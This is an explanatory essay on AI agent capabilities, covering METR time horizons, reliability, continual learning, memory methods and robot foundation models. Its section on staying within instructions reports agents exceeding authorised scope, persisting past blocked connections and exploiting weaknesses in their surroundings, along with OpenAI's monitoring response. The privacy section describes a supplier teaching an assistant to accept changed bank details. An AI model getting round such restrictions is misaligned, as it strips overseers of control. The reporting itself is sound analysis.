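Few employers could use an agent that failed half the time, unless checking its work was very cheap. The simplest way to estimate what it could do more reliably is to assume a constant failure rate, so that it is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point in the task. Then

probability of success = 0.5^(t/h)

With a 16-hour horizon, the agent has about a 4% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work, and it completes a 40-hour task only 18% of the time. Solving for the task length at a required success rate p gives

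t = h × log₂(1/p)

If an AI succeeds at 16-hour tasks 50% of the time and its failure rate is constant throughout a task, it would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 5 hours (16 × 0.32) and 99% of the time at tasks of about 14 minutes (16 × 0.0145 = 0.23 hours). Toby Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's earlier results well.

METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, well below the 5 hours predicted by the constant-rate model. The table compares that model with METR's logistic curve, taking the 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours. Fitting the curve to both horizons gives b of about 0.84, and the last two figures in the right-hand column are extrapolated from it.

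| Required success | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 95% | 71 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |

The difference suggests that agents don't simply accumulate random slips. If Mythos Preview failed at a constant rate, the measured 3.1 hours would imply a 50% horizon of just under 10 hours, so it does better on long tasks than its failures on shorter ones would predict. One likely reason is that some tasks are too hard for an agent whatever their length, while others are easy for it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

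An agent that gets through the early part of a task may also be less likely to fail later, because it has understood the problem or can fix its own mistakes. Errors in the figures for how long tasks take humans could produce the same pattern by weakening the measured relationship between task length and success. Running the agent again helps with random slips but not with tasks it can't do. An employer who knew which tasks the agent could do could safely hand those over.

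METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The 4- and 14-minute figures are therefore illustrations. A 99% threshold may also be too strict for many jobs. Epoch AI notes that METR's human testers completed only about half of the hour-long tasks they tried, although the pay encouraged them to guess quickly or give up early.

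### Programs to copy and questions to answer

Agents have completed tasks far longer than 16 hours when they could check their work as they went. Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode to test this. The agent can run a program from the command line, but it can't see the source code or use the web, and it has to write its own program that behaves the same way. This closely resembles the replication training that Mechanize proposed. Because the original code is hidden, the agent has to work out for itself how to structure the whole program.

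Import AI reports that agents had at least one perfect run on 17 of the 25 programs, and a run scoring above 99% on four more. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Claude Opus 4.7 completed one task in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR think the same task would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks, so assuming 40-hour weeks, the model cost at most about $3 for each hour of human work. Both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree, a 16,000-line program for handling evolutionary trees, in several programming languages. Agents did worst on ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

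These results count the best run, so they show what agents can do more than how often they do it. They also show why the constant-rate model can be too pessimistic. The model assumes that any mistake ruins the task, but an agent that can compare its program with the original at any moment can find and fix mistakes, although few jobs provide a finished correct version to compare against.

METR has also tested AI on the NanoGPT speedrun, a task with a clear score but no known answer, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains how METR used it to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people start to get more improvement than an AI for the same money. Two leading contributors' accounts implied that people spend about 16 hours on each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.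 Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve a project that was already highly optimised. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from two older models were noise. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas could in principle be used, but many were not very original. The agents had plenty of feedback, so their problem was probably a shortage of good ideas, made worse by a noisy score.

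Agents have done worse on research questions that can't be scored automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can complete the engineering without judging well what counts as a good answer.

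METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers this kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

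### How agents do on real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than the work in most jobs. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the people METR timed doing them were few and unrepresentative. He cites differences from real work that METR itself acknowledges: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks limit resources or penalize mistakes. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole and not just with automatic checks.

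OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work avoid some of these problems. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded. A success rate that includes these tasks would be a poor measure of autonomy, since the agent may have succeeded only because a person helped.

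OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November with estimates of how often agents finished by themselves.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit METR's curve to them, the 50% horizon is about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. It doubled every five months, close to METR's own trend. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. Agents seem to have become able to do many more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

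This is a rough calculation from four percentages, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's results for more task lengths and got a similar 80% horizon of 16 minutes, after allowing for unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. He puts Google's at about nine minutes. The horizons predicted from the models' benchmark scores are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

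Part of this gap arises because METR timed newcomers on its tasks, and Naam acknowledges that experts could be up to ten times faster. If they were ten times faster, a gap of three to four times would remain for other factors, such as vague instructions and standards that no program can check. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's horizons as the length of real work that AI can take over. But his title overstates his case, because OpenAI's 50% horizon has kept pace with the trend he criticises.

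Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement in its figures may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run trained models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

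That makes supervision difficult, because researchers are running more agents than they can watch. By October, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that at Anthropic, too, people were still directing the research when METR investigated, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

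### Whether software horizons apply to other work

Even a perfect measure of software work might reveal little about AI's ability to do other jobs. This is the main objection to METR's graph in the Epoch AI essay that used email as an example. The essay cites Tamay Besiroglu's point that if researchers had measured horizons on chess, AI would already have reached hours or days in the early 1990s, when nobody would have trusted it with a day's office work. The same method gives modern chess programs horizons of decades. Epoch AI concedes that Besiroglu had to guess how chess strength relates to human thinking time, but his point doesn't depend on exact numbers.

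Horizons can also be much shorter outside software. When the essay appeared in 2025, the best models could complete software tasks of about an hour half the time, but the best agents completed only a little over 40% of the roughly two-minute computer tasks in the first *OSWorld*.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested the objection on other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the level of METR's figures than on their growth. On *OSWorld 2.0*, the best reported agent fully completed 41.7% of tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours, which suggests that the 50% horizon for computer use is still under two hours. If the computer-use horizon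 is about a tenth of the software horizon, it is 3.3 doublings behind, or one to two years at four to seven months per doubling.

At a hackathon on the economics of AI, a team estimated how long a time horizon remote work requires. They took the O*NET tasks that Barnett's method had labelled as remote and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate how long a person would need for each one, excluding waiting time. They adjusted the model and prompt until the results roughly matched their own estimates for a hundred tasks. By these estimates, about 80% of the tasks take eight hours or less, few take more than a week, and only a handful take more than six months.

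The team then assumed that METR's horizon would keep doubling every seven months, in which case fewer than 20% of remote tasks would still be too long for agents in 2028, and almost none would be by 2030. This forecast considers only task length. It applies the software horizon to all remote work and counts a task as within reach if the agent succeeds half the time. Some task lengths are also very uncertain, with the estimate for doing and publishing research ranging from 40 hours to a year.

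Requiring 99% reliability instead of 50% delays the forecast date by years. If the failure rate is constant, the tasks AI can complete 99% of the time are 1/69 as long as those it can complete 50% of the time, a gap of 6.1 doublings. If task length doubles every seven months, closing that gap takes about three and a half years, which moves a 2030 forecast to 2033 or 2034. If it doubles every four months, the delay is about two years.

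Most remote tasks are short, according to the estimate. Opus 4.6 passed the eight-hour mark in February 2026, so if length were the main obstacle, agents could already do most remote tasks about half the time. But they score lower than that on whole freelance projects, and newer models' scores don't fall as projects get longer. Agents that lose track of a long job may also be forgetting what they did earlier, which is a memory problem.

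### Staying within instructions

An agent working alone must also do only what people have authorised. In 2026, agents exceeded their authorised scope several times, and AI companies delayed releases as a result. OpenAI paused internal use of one model after incidents that its existing tests had not predicted. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

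Greater ability can make this problem worse. A stronger agent keeps trying when it meets a blocked connection and may find a way around the block, while a weak one gives up. OpenAI said the persistence that lets a model pursue a goal over a long period can also lead it to find and exploit weaknesses in its surroundings. A longer time horizon therefore doesn't always bring companies closer to an agent they can leave unattended. METR checks for cheating on its tasks, but its time horizons don't measure whether an agent would respect a limit that kept it from reaching a real goal.

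Even rare violations add up. If an agent oversteps once in a thousand tasks and a company runs 10,000 tasks a day, the company has about ten incidents a day to find and deal with. A person could approve every risky step, but then the work would not be fully automated.

OpenAI's response included a monitoring system that checks an agent's actions during a task for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. The company also changed its training to help models remember their instructions during long tasks. Automatic monitoring costs much less than human supervision, but Clark points out that harmful behaviour gets harder to distinguish from useful work as agents take more actions.

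### A test of working alone

Agents would close this gap if they could do week-long assignments from many occupations as reliably as employees who already know the job, at no higher total cost. They could ask questions, but no more often than an experienced employee does, and nobody could step in to rescue them. Managers would accept or reject each result without knowing whether an agent or an employee had produced it.

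Such a test is affordable. With 300 assignments, it would measure the agents' acceptance rate to within three or four percentage points if that rate is about 90%. Having one employee do each assignment would take 12,000 hours and cost $1.8 million at METR's rate of $150 an hour.

Testing for scope violations needs many more attempts. If agents got through all 300 assignments without a violation, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that violations happen in fewer than about 1% of assignments. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a violation, including many in which breaking a rule was the easiest way to finish.

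## Remembering and learning from experience

Experienced employees are hard for an agent to match because much of what they know about their firm isn't written down. Suppose an assistant keeps a small manufacturer's books for six months. In January the controller corrects how it records freight. Bills from a supplier called Harlow belong under marketing because Harlow ships samples to trade shows, while all other freight is a cost of sales. In April the firm opens a separate account for trade shows, and Harlow's bills move there. By the end of June the controller has also made about sixty smaller corrections. Together they show which mismatches in the books are worth investigating, a pattern she has never stated and might find hard to put into words.

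The assistant has to consider a year's ledger all at once, recall what the controller said in January, and learn from practice so that by June it needs fewer corrections, even on unfamiliar kinds of invoices. People call all three abilities "memory", but progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others. Khoja and Hiscott list a much larger context window among GPT-5's main improvements over GPT-4, but GPT-5's score for storing new memories stayed at zero.

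### Keeping the whole history in view

The simplest method is to put every past invoice, email and correction into the context window. For each token, the model compares a list of numbers called a query with a list called a key for every earlier token. The better the match, the more that earlier token affects the result. An input of n tokens therefore takes about n²/2 comparisons in each of the model's attention units, so doubling the input quadruples the number of comparisons. Six months of full-time reading is roughly 20 million tokens, which would take 400 times as many comparisons as one million tokens.

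The model also has to store numbers for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. If it has 60 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each, it needs about a quarter of a megabyte per token. A million tokens would then fill the memory of three H100 chips, and the 20 million tokens in one firm's books would fill about sixty. Developers can reduce the computation and memory needed by skipping some comparisons or compressing what the model stores, but the model may then lose details that matter.

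Accuracy also tends to fall as the input grows, because the model has to pick out the relevant sentences from a larger number of irrelevant ones. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found that agents given their full history relied too much on recent examples and gave too little weight to older ones that still applied.

A long enough context window would let the bookkeeping assistant keep the January correction word for word, including the reason for it, and all the evidence for the controller's unstated pattern. The assistant might still fail to use that evidence in June, and the firm would have to supply the whole history again in every session.

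### Notes, search and summaries

A cheaper method keeps the history outside the model and retrieves only what seems relevant:

1. After each session, the scaffold saves passages of text in a database.
2. Software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When a new task arrives, the software does the same with the task and finds the passages with the closest numbers.
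4. The scaffold puts those passages, often about ten, into the context window.

Ten 200-token passages take up only 2,000 tokens, however long the history is. According to Transformer, Claude's apparent memory of its users is stored text like this, which the model can read without changing its weights.

A new freight bill from Harlow would probably bring up the January correction. A bill from another supplier for shipping samples might not, because the two texts share few words. The search could also return the January rule and miss the April change. It can't find the controller's pattern, since no single passage contains it.

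Summarising, or compaction, keeps more of the overall picture. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a shorter version of what has happened and continues from that. Claude Code and Codex do this automatically. It takes only an extra request to the model, but whatever the summary leaves out is no longer in the window. A summary might keep "Harlow freight is marketing" but drop the reason, and the assistant would then misclassify the freight if Harlow started delivering ordinary parts.

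Repeatedly summarising what a model has learned can make it perform worse, even when every fact that goes into the summaries is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it write down general lessons, revising them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it could solve only ten of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting caused the harm.

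They then let four models manage their own notes while working through a long series of puzzles. The table shows the percentage each solved.

| Model | No notes | At its best | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Notes helped all four models at first, but by the end only Sonnet 5 still did better with them than without. A bookkeeper could get through 400 transactions in a few weeks, so an assistant that got worse at this rate would run into problems within months.

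Zhang and colleagues trace the decline to three kinds of mistake. The models combined lessons from unrelated problems, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, and drew general rules from cases that were too similar. The bookkeeping assistant would make the second mistake if it shortened "Harlow's sample shipments are marketing" to "freight is marketing". Keeping the original records helps because the model can check them later. Agents that could choose between keeping records and summarising them mostly kept them, and solved twice as many puzzles as agents that had to summarise. But Zhang and colleagues point out that records grow without limit, so an agent that never summarises eventually faces the drawbacks of a long context again.

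### Training on experience

Fine-tuning stores experience in the model's weights. Engineers pair each of the assistant's past cases with the right answer, such as an invoice with its correct account, and train the model to give those answers. The firm no longer pays for the model to reread those cases, and the model can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words.

The drawback is catastrophic forgetting, which happens because the same weights serve many skills at once, so training on new material can erase old ones. Let θ stand for the weights, L for the model's error on some task, and ∇L for the direction in which changing the weights raises that error fastest. One training step on the new task, with step size η, is

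θ ← θ − η∇L_new

and the error on an old task changes by approximately

−η(∇L_old · ∇L_new)

If the two directions roughly agree, the product in brackets is positive and the old skill improves too, but if they oppose each other, the product is negative and the old skill gets worse. Training on invoices alone doesn't prevent this, because the training objective doesn't include the old error.

Developers can include it by mixing old examples with the new ones, if they still have the old data and can pay for the extra training. They can also leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on. The most common technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a grid of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are thin grids. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the add-on contains about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Removing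 the add-on restores the original model exactly. But while it is in place, the model can still do worse at other things, and Transformer reports that add-ons this small can't hold large changes in skill.

Fine-tuning is most likely to capture the controller's pattern, but sixty corrections are very few, and the model could easily learn a wrong pattern that fits them just as well. It would probably learn where Harlow's bills go, but it would not learn why, because the training pairs contain only invoices and accounts. Somebody would have to train it again after April.

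Forgetting is manageable when a model has only one job. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested several continual-learning methods on data from the German manufacturer Bosch, covering 25 product configurations that entered production over five years. The model had to predict maintenance needs for each new configuration without getting worse on those still in use. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with ordinary fine-tuning and other standard methods. Engineers at such a plant can check every older configuration after each update. But a bookkeeping assistant also has to write polite emails and spot fraudulent payment requests, and nobody could list every skill an update might damage.

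Some companies already sell retraining as a service. Inc. Russia describes Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees that investors recently valued at $300 million. Its customers choose an open model and connect Trajectory's platform to their work software. The platform collects data on the model's performance and uses it to retrain the model automatically. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, uses the platform to teach models the finer points of contract analysis. But a single manufacturer's accounts department can't gather as much feedback as Harvey can from similar work at many law firms.

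### Models that change while in use

Test-time training removes the separate training stage. The model reads a passage, such as a month of the firm's emails, and predicts each word from those before it. It uses its errors to adjust some of its weights, then does the next task with the adjusted weights. This counts as long-term learning only if the system keeps the changes, but keeping them brings back the risk of forgetting.

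Google's Titans design limits that risk by leaving the main model fixed and adding a small memory module, which changes its weights when its prediction is badly wrong. The January correction would be far from what the module predicted and leave a strong trace, while the hundredth ordinary freight bill would leave almost none. Because the module is small, new memories could still overwrite older ones.

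*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. In a standard model, the attention units respond to every new token, while the layers that hold most of the model's knowledge never change after training. The paper's model, HOPE, adds parts that update at speeds in between. Faster parts adapt sooner but also forget sooner, and some of what they forget can be recovered from slower parts. An assistant built this way might learn the Harlow rule in a fast part in January and, after enough Harlow bills, keep it in a slow one.

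HOPE did better than standard models on several tests, including learning a new language and answering questions about new documents. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with perhaps a trillion in a leading model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He also noted that people still had to prepare the training data, whereas an employee works out for herself which events are worth learning from. Behrouz doubted that his method would be enough.

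### Do agents get better with practice?

Many tests of memory measure only recall. LoCoMo uses questions about very long conversations, and LongMemEval tests whether a system can combine facts from different sessions, notice when a fact has changed, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. An assistant could do well on both by searching its notes and still make the same bookkeeping mistakes every month.

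Asawa and colleagues measured improvement directly on six tasks they built, each with a hidden pattern that an agent could discover only by doing the work. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It can run up to 15 queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some formats change, so part of what the agent has learned is out of date, much as the April change overrides the January rule.

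Each agent did every task twice, once with its history and once starting afresh on each question. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the history brought:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system had an average gain of about 25%. An agent would have that gain if it scored 20 out of 100 without its history and 40 with it, because it would have gained 20 of the 80 points still available.

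| Model and method | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.9% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, own notes | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4, retrieval | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, rules updated after each question | 8.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4, own notes | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than special memory systems. Most of the table supports this, but retrieval did equally well with GPT-5.4, whose full-history result had a margin of error of nine points. Stronger models also didn't necessarily learn more. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with its full history, less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6.

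The sales task comes closest to running a business. The agent repeatedly forecasts demand, and Sonnet 4.6 improved by the third forecast and stayed better. In Claude Code, it achieved 65% of the possible gain. On a task about disease studies, no system learned much, apparently because coincidental patterns in the data misled them. Each task lasted only tens of rounds, so the sales result doesn't show that an agent would keep improving for six months.

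*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses more realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer lists the bug fixes that affect an older chip design, then uses the list to diagnose a fault, patch the design, approve its security and write a notice for customers. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. With feedback and a second attempt, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of all assignments and finished 28 of the 120 tasks.

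The scoring exaggerates this apparent failure to learn. An agent that fails the first assignment automatically fails the other four. Opus 5 passed 103 first assignments, then between 66% and 85% of the assignments it reached at each later stage, with no steady decline, though the tasks it got furthest with were probably the easier ones. To pass an assignment, an agent also has to meet every one of about 27 requirements, and the AI grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual requirements. If its disagreements were independent, more than half of all submissions would contain at least one.

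The more serious problem is that the test didn't compare the results with a run in which the agent lost its memory between tasks, so nobody can tell how much experience helped the agents. *Continual Learning Exam* itself proposes that comparison.

### Agents against students

The most encouraging results come from games. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 text games written with hidden and often absurd rules, so that models could not already know them. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times in a row, as did between 21 and 30 college students. Scores are roughly out of 100, and improvement is the change from the first few rounds to the last few.

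| Player | Best round | Average round | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory between rounds | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

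(OpenCode is an open-source coding agent.) The best agents improved at least as much as the best students and scored higher on average. Without memory between rounds, Opus 5 didn't improve at all, so the agents' gains came from experience. The best students reached a slightly higher peak, but the comparison favours them because they were the best of more than 20 people in each game, while the agents' figures are averages over repeated trials. The students also tried more varied strategies, while agents tended to repeat whatever had partly worked.

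Li and colleagues then changed the characters or layout between rounds but kept the rules the same. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement fell from 4.9 points a round to 2.2, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. Weaker agents sometimes remembered a choice by its position on the menu and picked the same position after the menu changed. A bookkeeping assistant that learned to choose the third account in the list for Harlow's bills would make the same error if the firm added an account above it.

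The best agents can now learn simple rules in a few rounds about as well as people can, at least when they get a clear score after each round. An agent in an accounts department gets less feedback, because the controller may not notice a mistake for weeks and often fixes it herself without telling anyone.

### Did the 2026 predictions come true?

Continual learning had not been solved by November 2026, so Sholto Douglas's prediction for that year looks wrong. The agents in all three tests had fixed weights. Access to their history gave them at most about a quarter of the possible improvement on one test, and on another, a long series of revisions made their notes worse. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (October 2026) states that current agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments".

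Most of the memory features AI companies had released by then consisted of stored text, instruction files and automatic summaries. Google also lets customers train LoRA add-ons for its Gemini models, but customers have to choose to do so and supply the examples. These products help with recall but leave most of the learning to the user.

Other predictions have done better. Dwarkesh Patel expected some company to release a product called continual learning in 2026, and Trajectory's arguably qualifies, although Trajectory is a small startup, not a leading AI company. Dario Amodei's forecast of a year or two, made in February, runs until early 2028. The games give some support to his earlier remark that the problem is easier than it seems, since keeping the record of past rounds was enough for rapid learning. Extending that from ten rounds to six months may take only engineering. But notes deteriorated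 over 400 steps, which suggests that the harder part is deciding what to keep, and longer context windows only postpone that decision.

### What merging copies would be worth

An AI that learned no faster than a person could still be worth far more to its owner if its copies shared what they learned. Suppose 10,000 firms use the bookkeeping assistant and each copy gets ten useful corrections a month, for a total of 100,000. An accountant who got ten a month would collect 4,800 in a 40-year career, so the copies would gather about 20 careers' worth every month. All the customers would share the cost of training on the corrections, and a new customer's assistant would start with everyone else's experience.

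Copying one experienced agent is easy, as Richard Sutton pointed out to Sequoia Capital. He expects people to copy a robot that has already learned and let the copy go on learning from there. Merging agents that have learned different things is harder. One simple way is to average the changes in their weights:

merged weights = θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

where Δ is the change in one copy since they all started from θ. If most firms have taught their copies to spot duplicate invoices, that change largely survives. The change for Harlow's bills, which only one firm needs, shrinks to a ten-thousandth of its size, and where two firms have opposite habits, the changes cancel out.

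A developer could instead train one model on the records from every firm. The model would then have to learn which habits belong to which firm, and the models that Zhang and colleagues tested were bad at this kind of sorting. Their notes got worse faster when each revision mixed different kinds of task. Pooling the records would improve the assistant's general bookkeeping, but it would still have to learn each firm's habits separately, so the most likely arrangement is a shared model with those habits kept in notes or a small add-on.

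### Privacy and safety limits

Firms also have good reasons not to share their records, which contain salaries, customers' names and bank details. A model can sometimes reproduce rare passages from its training data. Deleting a fact from a notes file takes seconds, but removing it from merged weights may mean going back to an earlier version and training again without it. That is awkward in Europe, where people can often demand that a company erase their personal data. Some training methods protect privacy by limiting how much any single record can change the weights, but this also makes it hard to learn anything that appears in only one record, such as the reason for the Harlow exception.

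Learning after release also creates a safety problem, because the model in use is no longer quite the one the company tested. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for such models. Transformer adds that frozen weights protect against users deliberately teaching a model to behave badly. For example, a dishonest supplier might send several small invoices with changed bank details until an AI assistant learned to treat such changes as normal, then send a large one.

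A company could test every update before using it and keep the old version in case something went wrong. If 10,000 firms each had a copy that changed daily, that would take 10,000 rounds of testing a day. Merging the copies into a single model would reduce this to one round a day but make privacy harder to protect. Notes are easier to check and correct, since a manager can read them and delete a bad instruction.

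### A six-month test

To test whether AI can learn a job by doing it, researchers could put the assistant in 30 firms for six months. Each firm would also hire a bookkeeper and give both the same documents and access to the controller. Every month, the bookkeeper, the assistant and a copy of the assistant with its memory reset to the first day would handle the same 100 new transactions. Someone at the firm would mark the results without knowing who had produced them.

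The main result would be how far experience had brought the assistant towards the level of the person:

share of the gap closed = (errors of reset copy − errors of assistant) / (errors of reset copy − errors of bookkeeper)

If the reset copy got 20% of transactions wrong in June, the experienced assistant 14% and the bookkeeper 8%, the assistant would have closed half the gap between the reset copy and the bookkeeper. With 3,000 transactions a month, these error rates would be accurate to within one or two percentage points if mistakes were independent. But mistakes at the same firm would probably be similar, so adding firms would improve accuracy more than adding transactions.

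The assistant would close the gap in learning if it matched the bookkeeper by June at no higher total cost, including the controller's time, and adapted as quickly as the bookkeeper when each firm changed one of its rules in April. It would also have to score as well on tests of general skills and safety as it did on its first day, and reveal nothing about one firm to another.

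## How robots learn to handle objects, and where they fail

Even a perfect bookkeeping assistant could not pack the samples that Harlow ships to trade shows, because packing takes robotics, the fourth missing ability. Robots already navigate streets, warehouses and the seabed on their own, but most can handle objects reliably only in places that people have arranged for them.

### From pictures to movements

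The companies attempting the hardest tasks all use robot foundation models, which they train on broad data and then adapt to control robots on particular tasks. A common kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA). Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the boom in these models to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google had trained a model that handled text and images to produce robot actions directly. A VLA works in a loop, much as a computer-use agent does:

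1. Cameras photograph the scene, sensors report the position of the robot's arms, and a person gives an instruction such as "fold the towel".
2. The model turns all of this into tokens and processes them together.
3. It produces a short sequence of motor commands.
4. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence, and the loop starts again with new pictures.

One model from the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) plans 16 steps of a tenth of a second each, with 20 numbers per step. The robot carries out the first eight steps, which take 0.8 seconds, before the model plans again. Carrying out more steps between plans gives the model more time to compute, but the robot reacts later if something slips.

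TRI's model produces its commands by diffusion, a method that many image generators also use. It starts with random numbers and removes the noise over several rounds:

A_(k−1) = α[A_k − γ × ε(O, A_k, k)]

A_k is the set of commands with k rounds left, O is what the robot observes, ε is the model's estimate of the remaining noise, and α and γ control the size of each correction. Suppose half the people who demonstrated a task reached around the left side of a cup and half around the right. A robot using a model that learned the average movement would hit the cup, whereas a diffusion model normally produces a movement around one side.

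Many systems use separate parts for understanding and movement. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes π0.7, a model from the US startup Physical Intelligence. It combines a Google language model that has four billion weights with a smaller "action expert" that generates the movements. Anthropic has tested whether general-purpose models can supervise a vision-language-action model (VLA). The general-purpose models handle objects far better when they use a VLA than when they control the robot directly, but the combination still does slightly worse than the VLA alone. Supervision helps mainly on tasks that the VLA can't do by itself.

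### Why training data is scarce

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Hardly anyone had a reason to record the exact movements of their hands while washing up, so robotics companies have to collect most of their data themselves. They have several sources:

- **Teleoperation:** a person controls the robot remotely while it records the camera images and commands. This gives the most accurate data for that robot, but it is slow and expensive.
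- **Handheld grippers:** a person does the task with a tool shaped like the robot's gripper, so no robot is needed.
- **Simulation:** a virtual robot can practise thousands of times faster, but friction, soft materials and contact are hard to simulate accurately.
- **Video of people:** there is a great deal of it, but it shows neither motor commands nor how hard someone is pressing.
- **Robots' own attempts:** these include failures, which can teach a model bad habits if it can't tell them from successes.

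Generalist AI, another US startup, has one of the largest collections of physical interaction data, at over half a million hours. Lee notes that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 15 million hours to get through that much text, 30 times the hours in Generalist AI's collection. An hour of handling objects is not equivalent to an hour of reading, but the text was also easier to collect because OpenAI could download most of it.

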